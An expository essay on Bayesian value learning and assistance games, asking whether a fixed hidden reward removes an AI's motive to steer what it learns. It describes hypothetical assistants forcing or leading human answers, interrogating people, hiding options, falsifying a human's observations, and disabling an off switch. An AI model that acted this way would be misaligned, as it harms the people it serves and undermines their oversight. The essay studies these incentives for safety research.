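# Whether a fixed latent true reward stops Bayesian value learners from steering their own learning

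## Bayesian value learners and assistance games

A Bayesian value learner is an artificial agent that starts with a range of hypotheses about what its goal should be. It treats what people do and say as evidence about which hypothesis is correct, and acts on the probabilities it currently assigns them. This approach is a response to the fact that designers usually write the goal themselves and often get it wrong. In an example from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook, a vacuum robot that earns reward for cleaning up dirt does best by dumping the dirt out and cleaning it up again. The LessWrong entry *Value learning* quotes an alternative that Daniel Dewey proposed in 2011, which gives the agent a pool of possible utility functions, each with a probability that depends on everything the agent has done and observed so far.

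As an example, a household robot makes a morning drink for one person, who prefers either coffee or tea. A *reward function* assigns each outcome a number, with higher numbers for better outcomes. One candidate gives 1 for coffee and 0 for tea, and the other gives the reverse. The robot's *history* is the record of what it has seen and done so far. Its *policy* is the rule it uses to choose an action from its history, such as "make coffee if she has reached for the coffee tin more often than for the teapot".

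Before the robot has seen her do anything, it has a *prior*, a probability for each candidate. Suppose this is 30% for coffee and 70% for tea, because most people in the building drink tea. One morning she reaches for the coffee tin. To learn from this, the robot needs a *likelihood*, the probability of that reach under each candidate. She is half asleep and sometimes grabs the wrong tin, so suppose a coffee lover takes the coffee tin 88% of the time and a tea lover 12%. Bayes' rule multiplies prior by likelihood and rescales the results to sum to one. Coffee gets 0.30 × 0.88 = 0.264 and tea gets 0.70 × 0.12 = 0.084, so the *posterior* probability of coffee is about 76%. Making coffee now has an expected reward of 0.76, against 0.24 for tea, so the robot makes coffee.

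A full agent also needs beliefs about what its actions will cause. In *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Everitt and Hutter use one distribution for how the world responds to actions and a separate one for which utility function is right.

### Motivated value selection

The robot in the kitchen only watches, but an agent that can ask questions has some control over its evidence. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, explains why that might be dangerous. If an agent will pursue whatever values it ends up with, and can predict the answer to "Should I do this?", it may have a reason not to ask, or to ask in a way that gets a different answer. It could ask when people are tired, choose whom to ask, or use leading examples. In extreme cases it could bribe or threaten the respondent, or take over the channel and supply the answers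 itself. An agent is *steering* when it chooses actions because they push what it learns towards a reward that is easier to satisfy.

Armstrong's worked example, Cake or Death, is named after an Eddie Izzard sketch. An agent thinks its correct goal is equally likely to be baking cakes or killing people. It can bake one cake or kill three people, and it can first ask which goal is right. A badly designed agent scores its future actions by its present, evenly split values, which makes asking worth 1 and not asking worth 1.5, so it doesn't ask. The fix is to score each future by the values the agent will hold in that future. Asking is then worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2, so the agent asks. A LessWrong post, *Value learners and wireheading*, reaches the same rule using the example of a drone delivering a sandwich.

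But the repair fails if the agent can already tell that the answer will be "cake". Asking then leads for certain to one cake, worth 1. Not asking leaves the odds even, so three deaths have an expected worth of 1.5. The agent knows what it would hear but does not yet believe it. No Bayesian can be in that position about a matter of fact, because its present belief must equal the average of its possible later beliefs, weighted by their probabilities. Armstrong wants the same law to govern values, under the name "conservation of expected ethics". It says that no action may change the expected probability that a given utility function is correct. The law must also hold conditional on any fact, because the agent could still gain by avoiding a message such as "the right goal is the hard one", even though that message favours neither cake nor death on average.

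Armstrong states the requirement but gives no general method for building a value learner that meets it. The set-up doesn't guarantee it either, because the "correct" values there are whatever the agent's program counts as correct. One natural approach is to make the correct values a fact about the world that is settled before the agent acts.

### The assistance game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, built that arrangement into a game for two players, a human and an assistant (the paper's "robot"). Both players score by the human's reward function, and only the human knows what it is. Researchers now call any game of this kind an *assistance game*. Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, or CIRL, is the simplest member of the family, as Dylan Hadfield-Menell explained to Daniel Filan, host of the AI X-risk Research Podcast.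 A CIRL game has these parts:

- S, the set of world states s;
- Aᴴ and Aᴿ, the actions open to the human and to the assistant;
- T(s′ | s, aᴴ, aᴿ), the transition function, which gives the probability of each next state given the present state and both actions;
- Θ, the possible values of the latent reward parameter θ, together with the reward function R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ);
- P₀(s₀, θ), a joint prior over the starting state and θ, which both players know;
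- γ, a discount factor between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less.

Play begins with one draw from P₀, which fixes the starting state and θ. The human sees θ, but the assistant does not. At each step, both players see the current state, choose their actions and see what the other did. T then determines the next state. An optimal pair of policies maximizes the expected discounted sum of rewards, Σ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜᴴ, aₜᴿ; θ). Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that some optimal pair needs nothing from the history except the current state and the assistant's posterior over θ.

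The meaning of θ depends on the task. In the Minecraft game in *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025), θ is the house the player has in mind, specified block by block, out of more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possibilities. Placing or breaking a block correctly earns +1, and doing so wrongly earns −1. When the assistant builds the walls too high and the player breaks one of the extra blocks, the assistant infers the right height and removes the rest.

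Formally, both players "receive" the reward at each step, but the assistant never observes it. The assistant's policy takes only past states and actions as input, so it has to learn about θ from what the human does. The value of θ is drawn once, before play. The transition function changes only the state of the world, so neither player's actions can change θ.

*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) relaxes both details, the second only in part. In its repeated game, the assistant sees the reward that each round's actions earned, and θ can differ from one round to the next. But nature still fixes the whole sequence of θs before the first round, so the assistant's actions cannot affect what the human later wants. The paper also proves basic limits on learning to assist well when preferences can respond to earlier play.

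The definition's assumption that the human knows the reward from the start is harder to believe. Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, object that people are not aware of all their preferences, and that someone who could observe their own reward function might as well give it to the machine. They add that CIRL replaces the problem of specifying a reward with that of specifying a prior over rewards. Hadfield-Menell grants much of this in the interview with Filan. If θ is something like a person's welfare in the philosopher's sense, it may well stay fixed, but it is doubtful that the person sees it at the start. If θ is closer to how someone feels that day, their behaviour is a better guide to it, but it does not stay fixed. Lawrence Chan, who worked with Hadfield-Menell on a version in which the human discovers their own tastes by trying things,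 writes in *Post-mortem-ing my earliest ML research paper, 7 years later* that formalisms of this kind were too hard to apply directly to large models. The Minecraft assistant is a partial exception. The idealisation is still useful for studying manipulation, because a motive to manipulate that persists even when the human knows a fixed reward cannot be explained by a vague or shifting goal.

### Teaching and learning

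CIRL takes its name from inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine watches someone act and infers which reward function would make that behaviour optimal. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find two faults with using this method to build an assistant. First, a robot that watches a person's morning routine and adopts the reward it infers will try to get coffee for itself. CIRL avoids this by scoring both players by the human's reward. Second, the method assumes that the person acts as if alone, but making a cup as efficiently as possible is a poor way to teach a robot to make coffee. It would be better to explain the steps, show where the spare supplies are and let the robot practise, even if its first attempts are bad.

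Their office-supplies example shows this with numbers. The human makes two items, in any mix of paperclips and staples, while the assistant watches. The assistant then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ. Suppose θ is 0.49, so staples are worth slightly more. A human acting as if alone makes two staples, worth 1.02, and the assistant follows with 90 more, worth 45.9. If the human makes one of each, the human's own output is worth only 1.00, but the assistant then makes 50 of each, worth 50, so the total rises by about 4. In general, the staples-only route is worth 92(1 − θ) and the mixed route 51, and these are equal at θ = 41/92, or about 0.45. By symmetry, the paperclips-only and mixed routes are equal at θ = 51/92, or about 0.55. In the optimal pair of policies, the human therefore makes one of each whenever θ lies between those values,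 whereas a human acting as if alone would do so only at exactly 0.5.

The same thing happened in a simulated navigation task, where the human steers a robot around a grid and the robot must then find good squares by itself. The "expert" demonstration went straight to the best square and stayed there, so the robot learned little beyond that square's location. A demonstration computed to be informative visited both rewarding areas. Across 500 randomly drawn reward functions, the informative demonstrations did better on every measure. The shared reward gives the human a reason to teach and the assistant a reason to learn, without an added bonus for teaching or curiosity.

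The assistant also has to interpret the human's actions as possibly meant to teach it. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, call such a human pedagogic and such an assistant pragmatic, and give an example in which an assistant that isn't pragmatic fails. Two players are building one of two shapes from blocks, and each has one block left to place. The first shape needs both blocks at the side, and the second needs one at the side and one on top, in either order. The human places a block at the side. An assistant that assumes the human is acting alone reasons that this move was certain if the human wanted the first shape and had a probability of one half if the human wanted the second. If b was its prior for the first shape, its posterior is 2b/(1 + b), which is below one half whenever b is below one third. In that case it puts its block on top and completes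 the second shape. A human who wanted the first shape could not have prevented this with any move. A pragmatic assistant reasons that a human who wanted the second shape would have signalled it by placing the block on top. It therefore infers from the side placement that the human wants the first shape, and it is right whatever its prior, provided that the human does reason this way and makes no mistakes.

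### The human model

In an optimal pair, the assistant knows the human's policy and uses it as the likelihood. Nobody knows a real person's policy, so designers have to assume one. This assumption, called the *human model*, specifies the probability of each human action given θ and the situation. The 88% and 12% in the kitchen example were a human model.

By far the most common choice is the *Boltzmann-rational* human, for whom better actions are exponentially more likely but mistakes happen:

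P(aᴴ | s, θ) = exp(β Q(s, aᴴ; θ)) / Σₐ exp(β Q(s, a; θ))

Here Q(s, a; θ) is the total reward the human can expect after taking action a in state s if θ is the true parameter, and the sum in the denominator runs over all available actions. β sets how reliably the human chooses the better action. As *Human irrationality* (2021) explains, choices are uniformly random at β = 0 and approach perfect rationality as β grows. In the kitchen example, the two drinks differ in reward by 1, so with β = 2 the human reaches for the preferred drink with probability e²/(e² + 1), the 88% used above. If β were 0, the robot's belief that the human prefers coffee would have stayed at 30% after the reach for the coffee tin, whereas a very large β would have made it almost certain.

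A larger β does not always mean more learning. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues varied β, which sets how rational the robot in the grid expects its teacher to be, and the robot did best at an intermediate value. A robot that expects near-perfect behaviour expects many different reward functions to produce the same path, so the teacher cannot show it which of them is correct by taking that path.

The formula is appealing partly because it applies to many kinds of behaviour. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) shows that it covers comparisons between two options, physical corrections and even switching a robot off, if each is treated as a choice from a set that includes what the person could have done instead. It remains the standard model in reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method that trains chatbots on people's comparisons of their answers. According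 to *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026), designers usually treat β as one fixed number for the overall noisiness of the feedback. The model assumes that the more reward a mistake loses, the less often people make it.

The assistant can learn what the human wants from a prior over θ, a human model and Bayes' rule, and it is scored by the true θ whatever it comes to believe. Laidlaw and colleagues conclude that assistance games "remove incentives for deception", because the assistant's performance depends on the true latent reward and not on human feedback. Armstrong's agent stayed ignorant because its ignorance changed what counted as success, but an assistant in a CIRL game cannot change what counts as success. It can still influence the human's actions, which are its only evidence about θ. Does drawing θ once and hiding it remove the assistant's reason to manipulate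 that evidence?

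## Why a fixed reward should remove the motive to steer

Drawing θ before play and hiding it does remove the assistant's reason to steer, provided that three premises hold:

- The assistant's actions do not cause θ.
- The true θ determines how good an outcome is, whatever the human says and whatever the assistant believes.
- The assistant uses one joint model of θ and the human for two jobs. With it, the assistant predicts how the human will respond to each action, and also works out what that response reveals about θ.

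A designer who writes down a CIRL game and solves it gets all three at once, so they are easy to confuse, but they can fail separately. If the assistant can change what people want, its actions affect θ. If the designer defines the true reward as whatever the human ends up saying, the human's words determine the score. An agent might also predict people with one model and interpret them with another, although commenters on Stuart Armstrong's post *(C)IRL is not solely a learning process* (2016) disagreed about whether anyone would build such an agent.

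### The average belief cannot move

Write π for the assistant's policy and h for a complete history of play. Before acting, the assistant can work out how likely each history is under π and what it would believe about θ at the end of that history. Its expected final belief is the average of those final beliefs, weighted by the probability of each history:

Σₕ P(h | π) P(θ | h) = Σₕ P(h, θ | π) = P(θ | π) = P(θ)

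The first step multiplies the probability of a history by the probability of θ given that history to get their joint probability, which is valid only if both probabilities come from the same model. The second step sums over all histories, so the history drops out. The last step uses the premise that the assistant's actions do not cause θ, which leaves the prior over θ, and this does not depend on the policy.

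The final belief P(θ | h) doesn't depend on π either. The assistant chooses its actions from the history and never sees θ, so the probability of its actions is the same for every θ. That probability cancels out of Bayes' rule, which leaves only the human's responses as evidence.

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) gives this derivation starting from any point in a history. At every step, the expected next belief equals the present belief, so the belief is a martingale. This is the core of Armstrong's "conservation of expected ethics", which here follows from the premises.

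The result only constrains the average. The assistant can still choose how far its beliefs will spread out around that average: a clear question sends them close to 0 or 1, and asking nothing leaves them where they are. To see which it prefers, let b be a belief about θ and U(a; θ) the worth of a final action a when θ is true. An assistant that acts on b can expect

V(b) = maxₐ Σ b(θ) U(a; θ)

where the sum runs over θ. For any one action, this worth is a straight-line function of b. Taking the best of several straight lines gives a curve that bends upwards, so the average of V over a spread of beliefs is at least V at the average belief. Better evidence therefore never lowers the assistant's prospects, and usually raises them.

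The statistician I. J. Good proved a general version of this in 1967. Neth (2025) sets out its conditions in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*. The agent must maximise expected utility and be certain that it will update by Bayes' rule. Learning must not change the agent's options or its utility function.

### An easy reward and a hard one

Suppose a human wants either an easy thing or a hard thing, with equal probability. The assistant earns 10 for providing the easy thing if the human wants it, 1 for providing the hard thing if the human wants that, and 0 for providing the wrong one. Before acting, it can ask the human which they want in one of three ways. If it asks honestly, the human tells the truth. If it asks a leading question, a human who wants the easy thing always says "easy", and a human who wants the hard thing says "easy" 60% of the time. If it uses force, the human always says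 "easy".

| How the assistant asks | Chance of hearing "easy" | Belief in "easy" after hearing it | Average final belief in "easy" | Expected reward if θ sets it | Expected reward if the answer sets it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honestly | 50% | 100% | 50% | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| With a leading question | 80% | 62.5% | 50% | 5.2 | 8.2 |
| By force | 100% | 50% | 50% | 5.0 | 10.0 |

The leading question makes the answer "easy" more common, but the assistant knows why and gives each such answer less weight, so the two effects cancel exactly. If the assistant forces the answer, everyone says the same thing, so it learns nothing and does no better than if it had never asked. It then serves the easy reward, which is right half the time, and earns 5 on average. Asking honestly earns 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 1 = 5.5. The extra 0.5 comes from serving the hard reward when the human wants it.

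The last column shows an agent whose reward is defined by the answer. It earns 10 by forcing the answer "easy", because that answer makes the easy reward the correct one to serve. Its gain from forcing grows with the size of the easy reward. If the easy reward were worth 1,000, the agent would earn 1,000 by forcing the answer and 500.5 by being honest. The assistant whose reward depends on θ would still lose 0.5 by forcing it.

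That margin is small. If answering an honest question took enough of the human's time to lower the reward by more than 0.5, the assistant would stop asking and serve the easy reward. It would then act without knowing the true reward, but it would still have nothing to gain from a fake answer.

### Uninfluenceable learning

Armstrong, Leike and colleagues define the property that protects the assistant here in terms that cover learning processes of many kinds. A reward-learning process ρ is any rule that gives a probability P(R | h, ρ) to each reward function R at the end of a complete history h. The rule might be careful inference or it might be "believe whoever spoke last". An environment μ specifies how the world, including the people in it, responds to each course of action, and ξ is the agent's prior over environments. The process is *uninfluenceable* for that prior if there is some distribution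 η, giving the probability of each reward function in each environment, such that for every R and every h

P(R | h, ρ) = Σ P(R | η, μ) P(μ | h, ξ)

where the sum runs over the environments μ. In words, the agent learns about its reward only by learning which environment it is in, and the environment alone settles the reward, or at least the odds of each reward. The agent's actions can change what it finds out about the environment. They cannot change which environment it was in all along. An assistance game fits this definition if θ counts as one of the facts about the environment, because η then simply reads θ off.

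The numbers 10 and 1 come from that paper's running example, in which a child asks a parent which career to follow and accepts the first answer. Becoming a banker brings an easy reward of 10, and becoming a doctor brings 1. If the child knows that the parents agree but not which career they favor, asking either parent reveals which of two worlds the child lives in, and the learning process is uninfluenceable. But if the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child can determine the career by choosing which parent to ask. The process is then *riggable*, meaning that the agent's policy can shift the expected learned reward.

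The child follows the same rule in both cases, but the prior over environments differs. Whether a learning rule is uninfluenceable therefore depends on the agent's beliefs about the world. If a child wrongly believed that the parents agreed, the learning process would formally be uninfluenceable, but the child's career would still depend on which parent they happened to ask.

Timing can make the same difference. Armstrong and colleagues imagine telling an agent to maximise the reward that someone wrote in an envelope an hour ago. An agent that properly obeys can only find out what that person wrote. But if the agent is told to maximise whatever reward the envelope will contain in an hour, it can write the note itself.

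### The argument as a causal diagram

One can also reach this conclusion by tracing causes, without calculating probabilities. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, draw the agent's situation as a causal influence diagram. The nodes stand for the agent's actions, its rewards and other relevant variables. An arrow from X to Y means X may affect Y, and an arrow into an action shows what the agent knows when it chooses.

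They count an event as an *instrumental goal* if the agent can cause it and it would raise the agent's reward. Influencing a variable can therefore be an instrumental goal only if a chain of arrows leads from one of the agent's actions to that variable and on to a reward. Without such a chain, the agent has no motive to influence the variable, however capable it becomes. A chain shows only that a motive is possible, because the effect along it may be zero.

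Everitt, Hutter and colleagues use the term *direct learning* for designs, such as CIRL, in which the reward depends on the user's intended reward function itself. In their diagram, arrows run from this function, Θ* (which corresponds to θ), to the rewards and to the data the user provides. No arrow leads into Θ*, so changing it cannot be an instrumental goal. But the agent's actions can affect what the user says, which affects the agent's later actions and, through them, the reward. The agent could therefore have a motive to influence the data, though it remains to be determined what kind of motive that would be.

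*Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) shows that when an agent that makes a single decision would gain by influencing a variable, the gain comes from direct control, better information, or both. Direct control means that the variable affects the reward by a route that bypasses the agent's decision. The paper's example is a system that uses the step count from a fitness tracker to recommend how much a person should eat, with the aim of making the person fit. The system would gain through direct control if the person exercised more, and through better information if a firmware update made the step count more accurate. Inflating the step count would only make its recommendation worse.

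A direct learning agent relates to the user's data as this system relates to the step count, as long as the data affect rewards only through the agent's own actions. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues state three assumptions, numbered 1′ to 3′, that ensure this.

Assumption 1′ is that the data are private to the agent, so that no arrow leads from the data to later states of the world. This assumption fails if a flatmate overhears the person say "coffee" and puts the kettle on, because the word then affects the kitchen independently of the robot. If a boiling kettle is useful for either drink, the robot could gain by getting her to say "coffee" whether or not she means it. Assistance games usually break this assumption, because the human actions that serve as evidence also change the world.

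Assumption 2′ is that the data reveal nothing about how the world will develop, so no arrow leads from Θ* to the states. This ensures that the information the robot seeks is only about her preferences. If coffee drinkers also tended to leave the house early, the robot might ask her about drinks to learn her timetable rather than to serve her preferences better.

Assumption 3′, that the rewards do not depend on the data, represents in the diagram the premise that the true θ determines the score. Without it, arrows would lead from the agent's action to the user's answer and from there directly to the reward, as with the agent that earned 10 by force.

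Under assumptions 1′ and 3′, the data can affect reward only through the agent's own actions, so they can matter only as information. Assumption 2′ means that they are informative only about Θ*. The only instrumental goal that a direct learning agent may have for the user's data is therefore to make them more informative about the intended reward function (Claim 4). The 2019 proof covers a single decision, and Everitt, Hutter and colleagues extend its reasoning to a sequence of decisions.

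A small grid world illustrates how a direct learning agent differs from an ordinary reward maximiser. An agent can push rocks and diamonds into a goal area, and the user wants only diamonds there. The program that calculates the reward starts out wrong and rewards rocks. It switches to diamonds if the agent visits the user, but the agent can also change the program's settings by standing on certain squares. An ordinary reward maximiser sets both rocks and diamonds to score +1 and collects both. A direct learning agent that knows the user is reliable goes to the user as soon as possible, learns that diamonds are the goal and collects those. If the grid also contained an unreliable source, the agent would not change its beliefs about the goal based on what that source told it.

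Claim 4 excludes influence that favours one answer because that answer would be convenient. It still leaves the agent with a motive to influence the user to get information, and that influence can be harmful. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues give the example of an agent that forcefully interrogates someone to find out what they prefer.

### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) argue in *The Off-Switch Game* that a robot which is uncertain about θ will leave its off switch alone, because the human's decision to switch it off gives it information. In their model, the robot is considering an action a, which is worth Uₐ to the human. The human knows Uₐ, but the robot doesn't. The robot can carry out the action without waiting for the human, for example by disabling the switch first; switch itself off, which is worth 0; or announce the action and wait for the human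 to allow it or switch the robot off.

Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 60% and −10 with probability 40%. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. If the robot waits, a rational human allows the action in the 60% of cases where it is good and stops it in the rest, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6. The robot gains 4 by letting the human control the switch, because it avoids a loss of 10 in 40% of cases.

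Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues call this gain Δ, the value of waiting minus the value of the better of the other two options. They prove that with a rational human, Δ is never negative, and is positive whenever the robot thinks the action could turn out either good or bad. High confidence makes the gain smaller but doesn't remove it. In an example Neth adapts from Stuart Russell, a software assistant called Rob can book a hotel for Alice. Rob thinks the booking's value to her is equally likely to lie anywhere between −10 and 90, and so is 90% sure she would like it. Booking outright has an expected value of 40, and asking first raises it to 40.5.

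The gain comes entirely from the link between the human's choice and Uₐ. If the human pressed the switch at random half the time, waiting would be worth only 1, compared with 2 for acting, and the robot would have no reason to keep the switch. A robot that is certain of Uₐ also gains nothing by asking a perfectly rational human, and it loses by asking a fallible one. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues don't always consider it a fault for a robot to have no reason to defer. They point out that it would be irresponsible for a self-driving car to show a big red off switch to a toddler it is taking to preschool alone.

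For a robot whose belief about Uₐ is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², they derive the balance exactly:

Δ = σ² E[π̇ᴴ] − |μ| Pr(C)

Here π̇ᴴ is the rate at which the human becomes more likely to allow the action as its value Uₐ rises, and C is the event that the human overrules the robot's best guess. The robot's uncertainty favours waiting more strongly when the human's choice is more responsive to Uₐ, while its confidence counts against waiting in proportion to how often the human would overrule it. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) starts from the same idea, that a robot has less reason to defer if it is too certain of what the human wants and knows that the human is irrational.

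Making the robot as unsure as possible doesn't solve the problem. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the correct Bayesian posterior, and extra uncertainty made it more deferential but less useful. They also note that in their game the human is the only source of information about Uₐ. A robot with another source might disable the switch, consult that source and then decide.

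How much human error the robot tolerates depends on its prior. In the ±10 example, if the human makes the wrong choice with probability ε, waiting is worth 6 − 10ε, and the robot keeps waiting until errors reach 40%. Rob is more confident about the hotel, so he stops deferring to Alice once the chance of a misleading answer passes about 1.2%. Neth objects that this brings back the difficulty the off-switch argument was supposed to avoid, because the designer must now specify a prior instead of a reward. Leike and colleagues made the same point about CIRL. Rob's refusal to defer may be good judgement if his prior is reasonable, but it could be disastrous if his prior is strange.

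This is a strong objection to the claim that uncertain machines will always let people switch them off. It is a weaker objection to the argument about steering, because deferring is different from learning. When Rob defers, it gives up the option of ignoring Alice's answer after hearing it. If it kept that option, Good's theorem would apply and listening could never make it worse off. With a 2% chance of a misleading answer, listening is worth 40, because Rob will book the hotel whatever Alice says, and deferring is worth slightly less. Neth calls an incentive to listen without obeying "cold comfort", but it gives Rob no incentive to influence what Alice says.

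Neth has another objection, which does apply to the argument about learning. Exact Bayesian updating is computationally intractable in general, so real agents will at best approximate it. If an agent gives any probability to updating wrongly, then in some situations it will maximise expected utility by refusing free information. An agent that gives extra weight to worst cases can also prefer to refuse it. The convexity argument above does not cover such agents, and they might avoid a question that the idealised assistant would ask.

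### No motive does not mean no manipulation

The argument concerns what the assistant expects to gain, and it does not follow that the assistant's behaviour leaves people unmanipulated. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) makes this distinction explicit. Under its formal test, an agent has a motive to control a variable if the agent's decision changes its expected utility through that variable. The test ignores side effects, so every optimal policy might affect the variable in the same way without the agent having a motive to control it. The paper describes a recommender that is rewarded for the clicks predicted by a separate model of the user's original tastes. The recommender has no reason to change the user's opinions, but the posts it shows may change them anyway.

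Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) say in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* that removing the motive is enough only if the thing at risk is *stable*, meaning that actions not aimed at it are unlikely to damage it. They compare it to a puzzle box, which opens easily when pressed in the right places but survives random fumbling and even use as a mallet. They suggest that people's political beliefs might be stable in this way, but they call proving that a system is stable an open challenge.

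An assistant in an assistance game has some protection against side effects that spoil its evidence, because it loses reward when the human can tell it less. But it has to recognise when it is causing this, which requires a correct model of how people respond. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues explain that this is hard to guarantee because the agent never observes θ, so it cannot learn from its data how θ gives rise to human behaviour. It depends on the designer's human model, and the usual Boltzmann-rational model does not describe data that the agent has tampered with, since people under pressure need not behave that way.

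Suppose the designer of the assistant in the table supplied a model in which people answer leading questions as truthfully as honest ones. The assistant then expects 5.5 from either. If the leading question is slightly quicker to ask, the assistant asks it, only to save time. It hears "easy" in 80% of cases and is certain each time that the answer is true. It expects its average belief in "easy" to stay at 50%, but the actual average is 80%. Three in ten of the people it serves wanted the hard thing, but said "easy" under pressure and got nothing.

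## Motives to influence the human that remain

An assistant with a fixed θ and a correct human model gains nothing from a convenient answer, but it can still gain by influencing the human to give better evidence than people would volunteer. It may also gain by changing how the human acts, because the human's actions in an assistance game affect outcomes as well as providing evidence.

### The motive to learn more

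Under Claim 4, the human's data is useful to a direct learning agent only as information about θ. The claim doesn't limit how the agent gets that information. In the earlier example of an easy reward and a hard one, acting without an answer is worth 5 and acting on a truthful answer is worth 5.5. Suppose the human would rather not say which she wants. If pressing her produces the truth but makes her worse off by c, the assistant presses her whenever c is below 0.5. If both rewards were a thousand times larger, it would press her whenever c was below 500.

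The penalty c can only come from θ. The reward function scores everything that happens in the game, including the questioning, so an assistant whose candidate reward functions cover how people are treated has a reason to be gentle. If the candidates only concern drinks, c is zero under all of them, and the assistant will interrogate her for any gain, however small. Leaving c out when she does mind is an error in the model. Even with a correct model, though, the assistant only weighs her distress against the gain. If it thinks there is a 10% chance that pressing her would carry a penalty of 4 and a 90% chance that she wouldn't mind, the expected penalty is 0.4, and it will press her if it expects to gain more than that.

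Discounting adds to this motive. Everitt and colleagues point out that uninfluenceable learning does not stop an agent from speeding up its learning by undesirable means. Suppose the human would tell the assistant what she prefers five steps from now without being pressed, and the discount factor is 0.99. Learning this now is worth 5.5, while waiting is worth 5.5 × 0.99⁵, or about 5.23, so the assistant presses her now if doing so reduces her reward by less than 0.27.

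The assistant may treat the human badly, but none of this is steering, because the assistant has no preference about what she says. If an interrogation works, she answers "hard" exactly as often as she wants the hard thing.

### Human actions that change the world

Claim 4 also assumes that the human's data are private to the agent, which is not true in an assistance game. In *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams*, Everitt, Kumar and colleagues (2019) draw CIRL with two arrows leaving each human action. One goes to the assistant's next decision, because the assistant sees what the human did, and the other goes to the next state of the world, which affects the reward. The assistant can therefore change the state to influence the human's action, and through that action the next state and its reward. This route passes through no later decision by the assistant, so the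 assistant may have an incentive to change what the human does for its effect on the reward.

The half-asleep woman in the kitchen has an 88% chance of taking the tin she wants. Suppose she now makes her own drink, and the robot can put the tea out of reach before she comes in. It has watched her take the coffee tin on two mornings, which has raised its belief that she prefers coffee from 30% to about 96%. By the robot's estimate, hiding the tea gives her a 96% chance of getting the drink she prefers, compared with 88% if it leaves both tins out. If it counts only that morning's reward, it hides the tea. After one morning, its belief was about 76%, which is below 88%, so it would have left both tins out.

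The robot isn't steering its learning here either. It knows why she took the coffee, so her choice doesn't change its belief, and it is pursuing the reward it thinks is hers. But it has also stopped itself from learning from her choices. If she is among the 4% who prefer tea, she gets coffee every morning and her choice of tin never reveals the mistake. The value of what it might learn on later mornings could hold the robot back, as could any weight that θ gives to her choosing for herself.

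### Hiding things from the human

In CIRL, both players see the whole state of the world. In *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) drop that assumption and give each player a separate, possibly incomplete observation. They ask whether an assistant that fully shares the human's goals would ever reduce what the human can see.

An action is *observation-interfering* if the assistant has another action with the same effect on the world and the same immediate reward that gives the human a more informative observation. One observation is more informative than another if someone who doesn't know the true state could turn the first into the second by deleting parts or adding noise, but could not do the reverse. Emmons and colleagues avoid the word "deception" because a human who knows the assistant's policy can still hold calibrated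 beliefs, although interference makes her less certain.

If the assistant knows nothing that the human doesn't, some optimal pair of policies involves no interference. In one example, the assistant tries to install CUDA on a machine that keeps no logs, and the attempt works half the time. The human then decides whether to run an experiment, which earns 1 if the installation worked and loses 2 if it failed. Without a log, she does best not to run it, for a reward of 0. The optimal assistant switches logging on first, which reveals its own failures, so she runs the experiment only when it will work and the average reward is 0.5.

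Private information can give the assistant a reason to interfere with what the human sees. Suppose the human asks for a list of available CUDA versions, and only the assistant can see which of them are compatible with her other software. It can't send her a message, but it can remove items from the list. The optimal assistant removes every incompatible version, and she installs any version that remains. Each removal is an interfering action, and every optimal pair of policies in this game includes some interference.

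This seems to conflict with the theorem that free information never hurts. Emmons and colleagues resolve the conflict by judging whole policies instead of single actions. A human who knows only that some versions are missing has lost information. But if she knows that the assistant removes exactly the incompatible ones, she can learn from the shorter list which versions are compatible, which the full list would not show. They prove that every partially observable assistance game has an optimal pair of policies in which the assistant's policy, taken as a whole, does not interfere. Roughly, if a policy does interfere, a more informative one can replace it without loss, because the human can ignore the extra detail.

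That theorem assumes the human plays her part in the optimal pair, but a real person may just pick whatever looks best to her. Emmons and colleagues give an example with a computing cluster. A human chooses between two machines, and later the assistant chooses one for her. She cares a lot about whether a machine is built around graphics processors (GPUs) or CPUs, and a little about which company made the CPU. Her own choice is worth 1 if she gets what she prefers, and the assistant's later choice is worth 10 if it picks the right type. Both machines she is choosing between are CPU machines, made by different companies, but the assistant can make one look like a GPU machine.

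Suppose all her preferences are equally likely. If the assistant shows her the truth, she picks her favourite make and earns 1. The assistant learns nothing about whether she prefers GPUs, so its later choice is right half the time and earns 5 on average, for a total of 6. If it shows her the false choice, it learns from her pick which type she prefers. She gets her favourite make only half the time, which is worth 0.5 on average, but the assistant's later choice is certain to be right and earns 10, for a total of 10.5. The assistant therefore does better by falsifying her options, and this counts as interference even when its policy is judged as a whole. She could avoid this by using a code, such as taking the first machine if she prefers GPUs, but few people would think of that.

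The assistant could also ask her. Emmons and colleagues prove that if the assistant can send the human everything it sees, without penalty, it no longer needs to interfere to pass on private information. If the human can also send messages back, the two can act optimally together without interference, even if she takes her options at face value. Emmons and colleagues still expect the problem to persist in practice, because messages take people's time and can be misunderstood.

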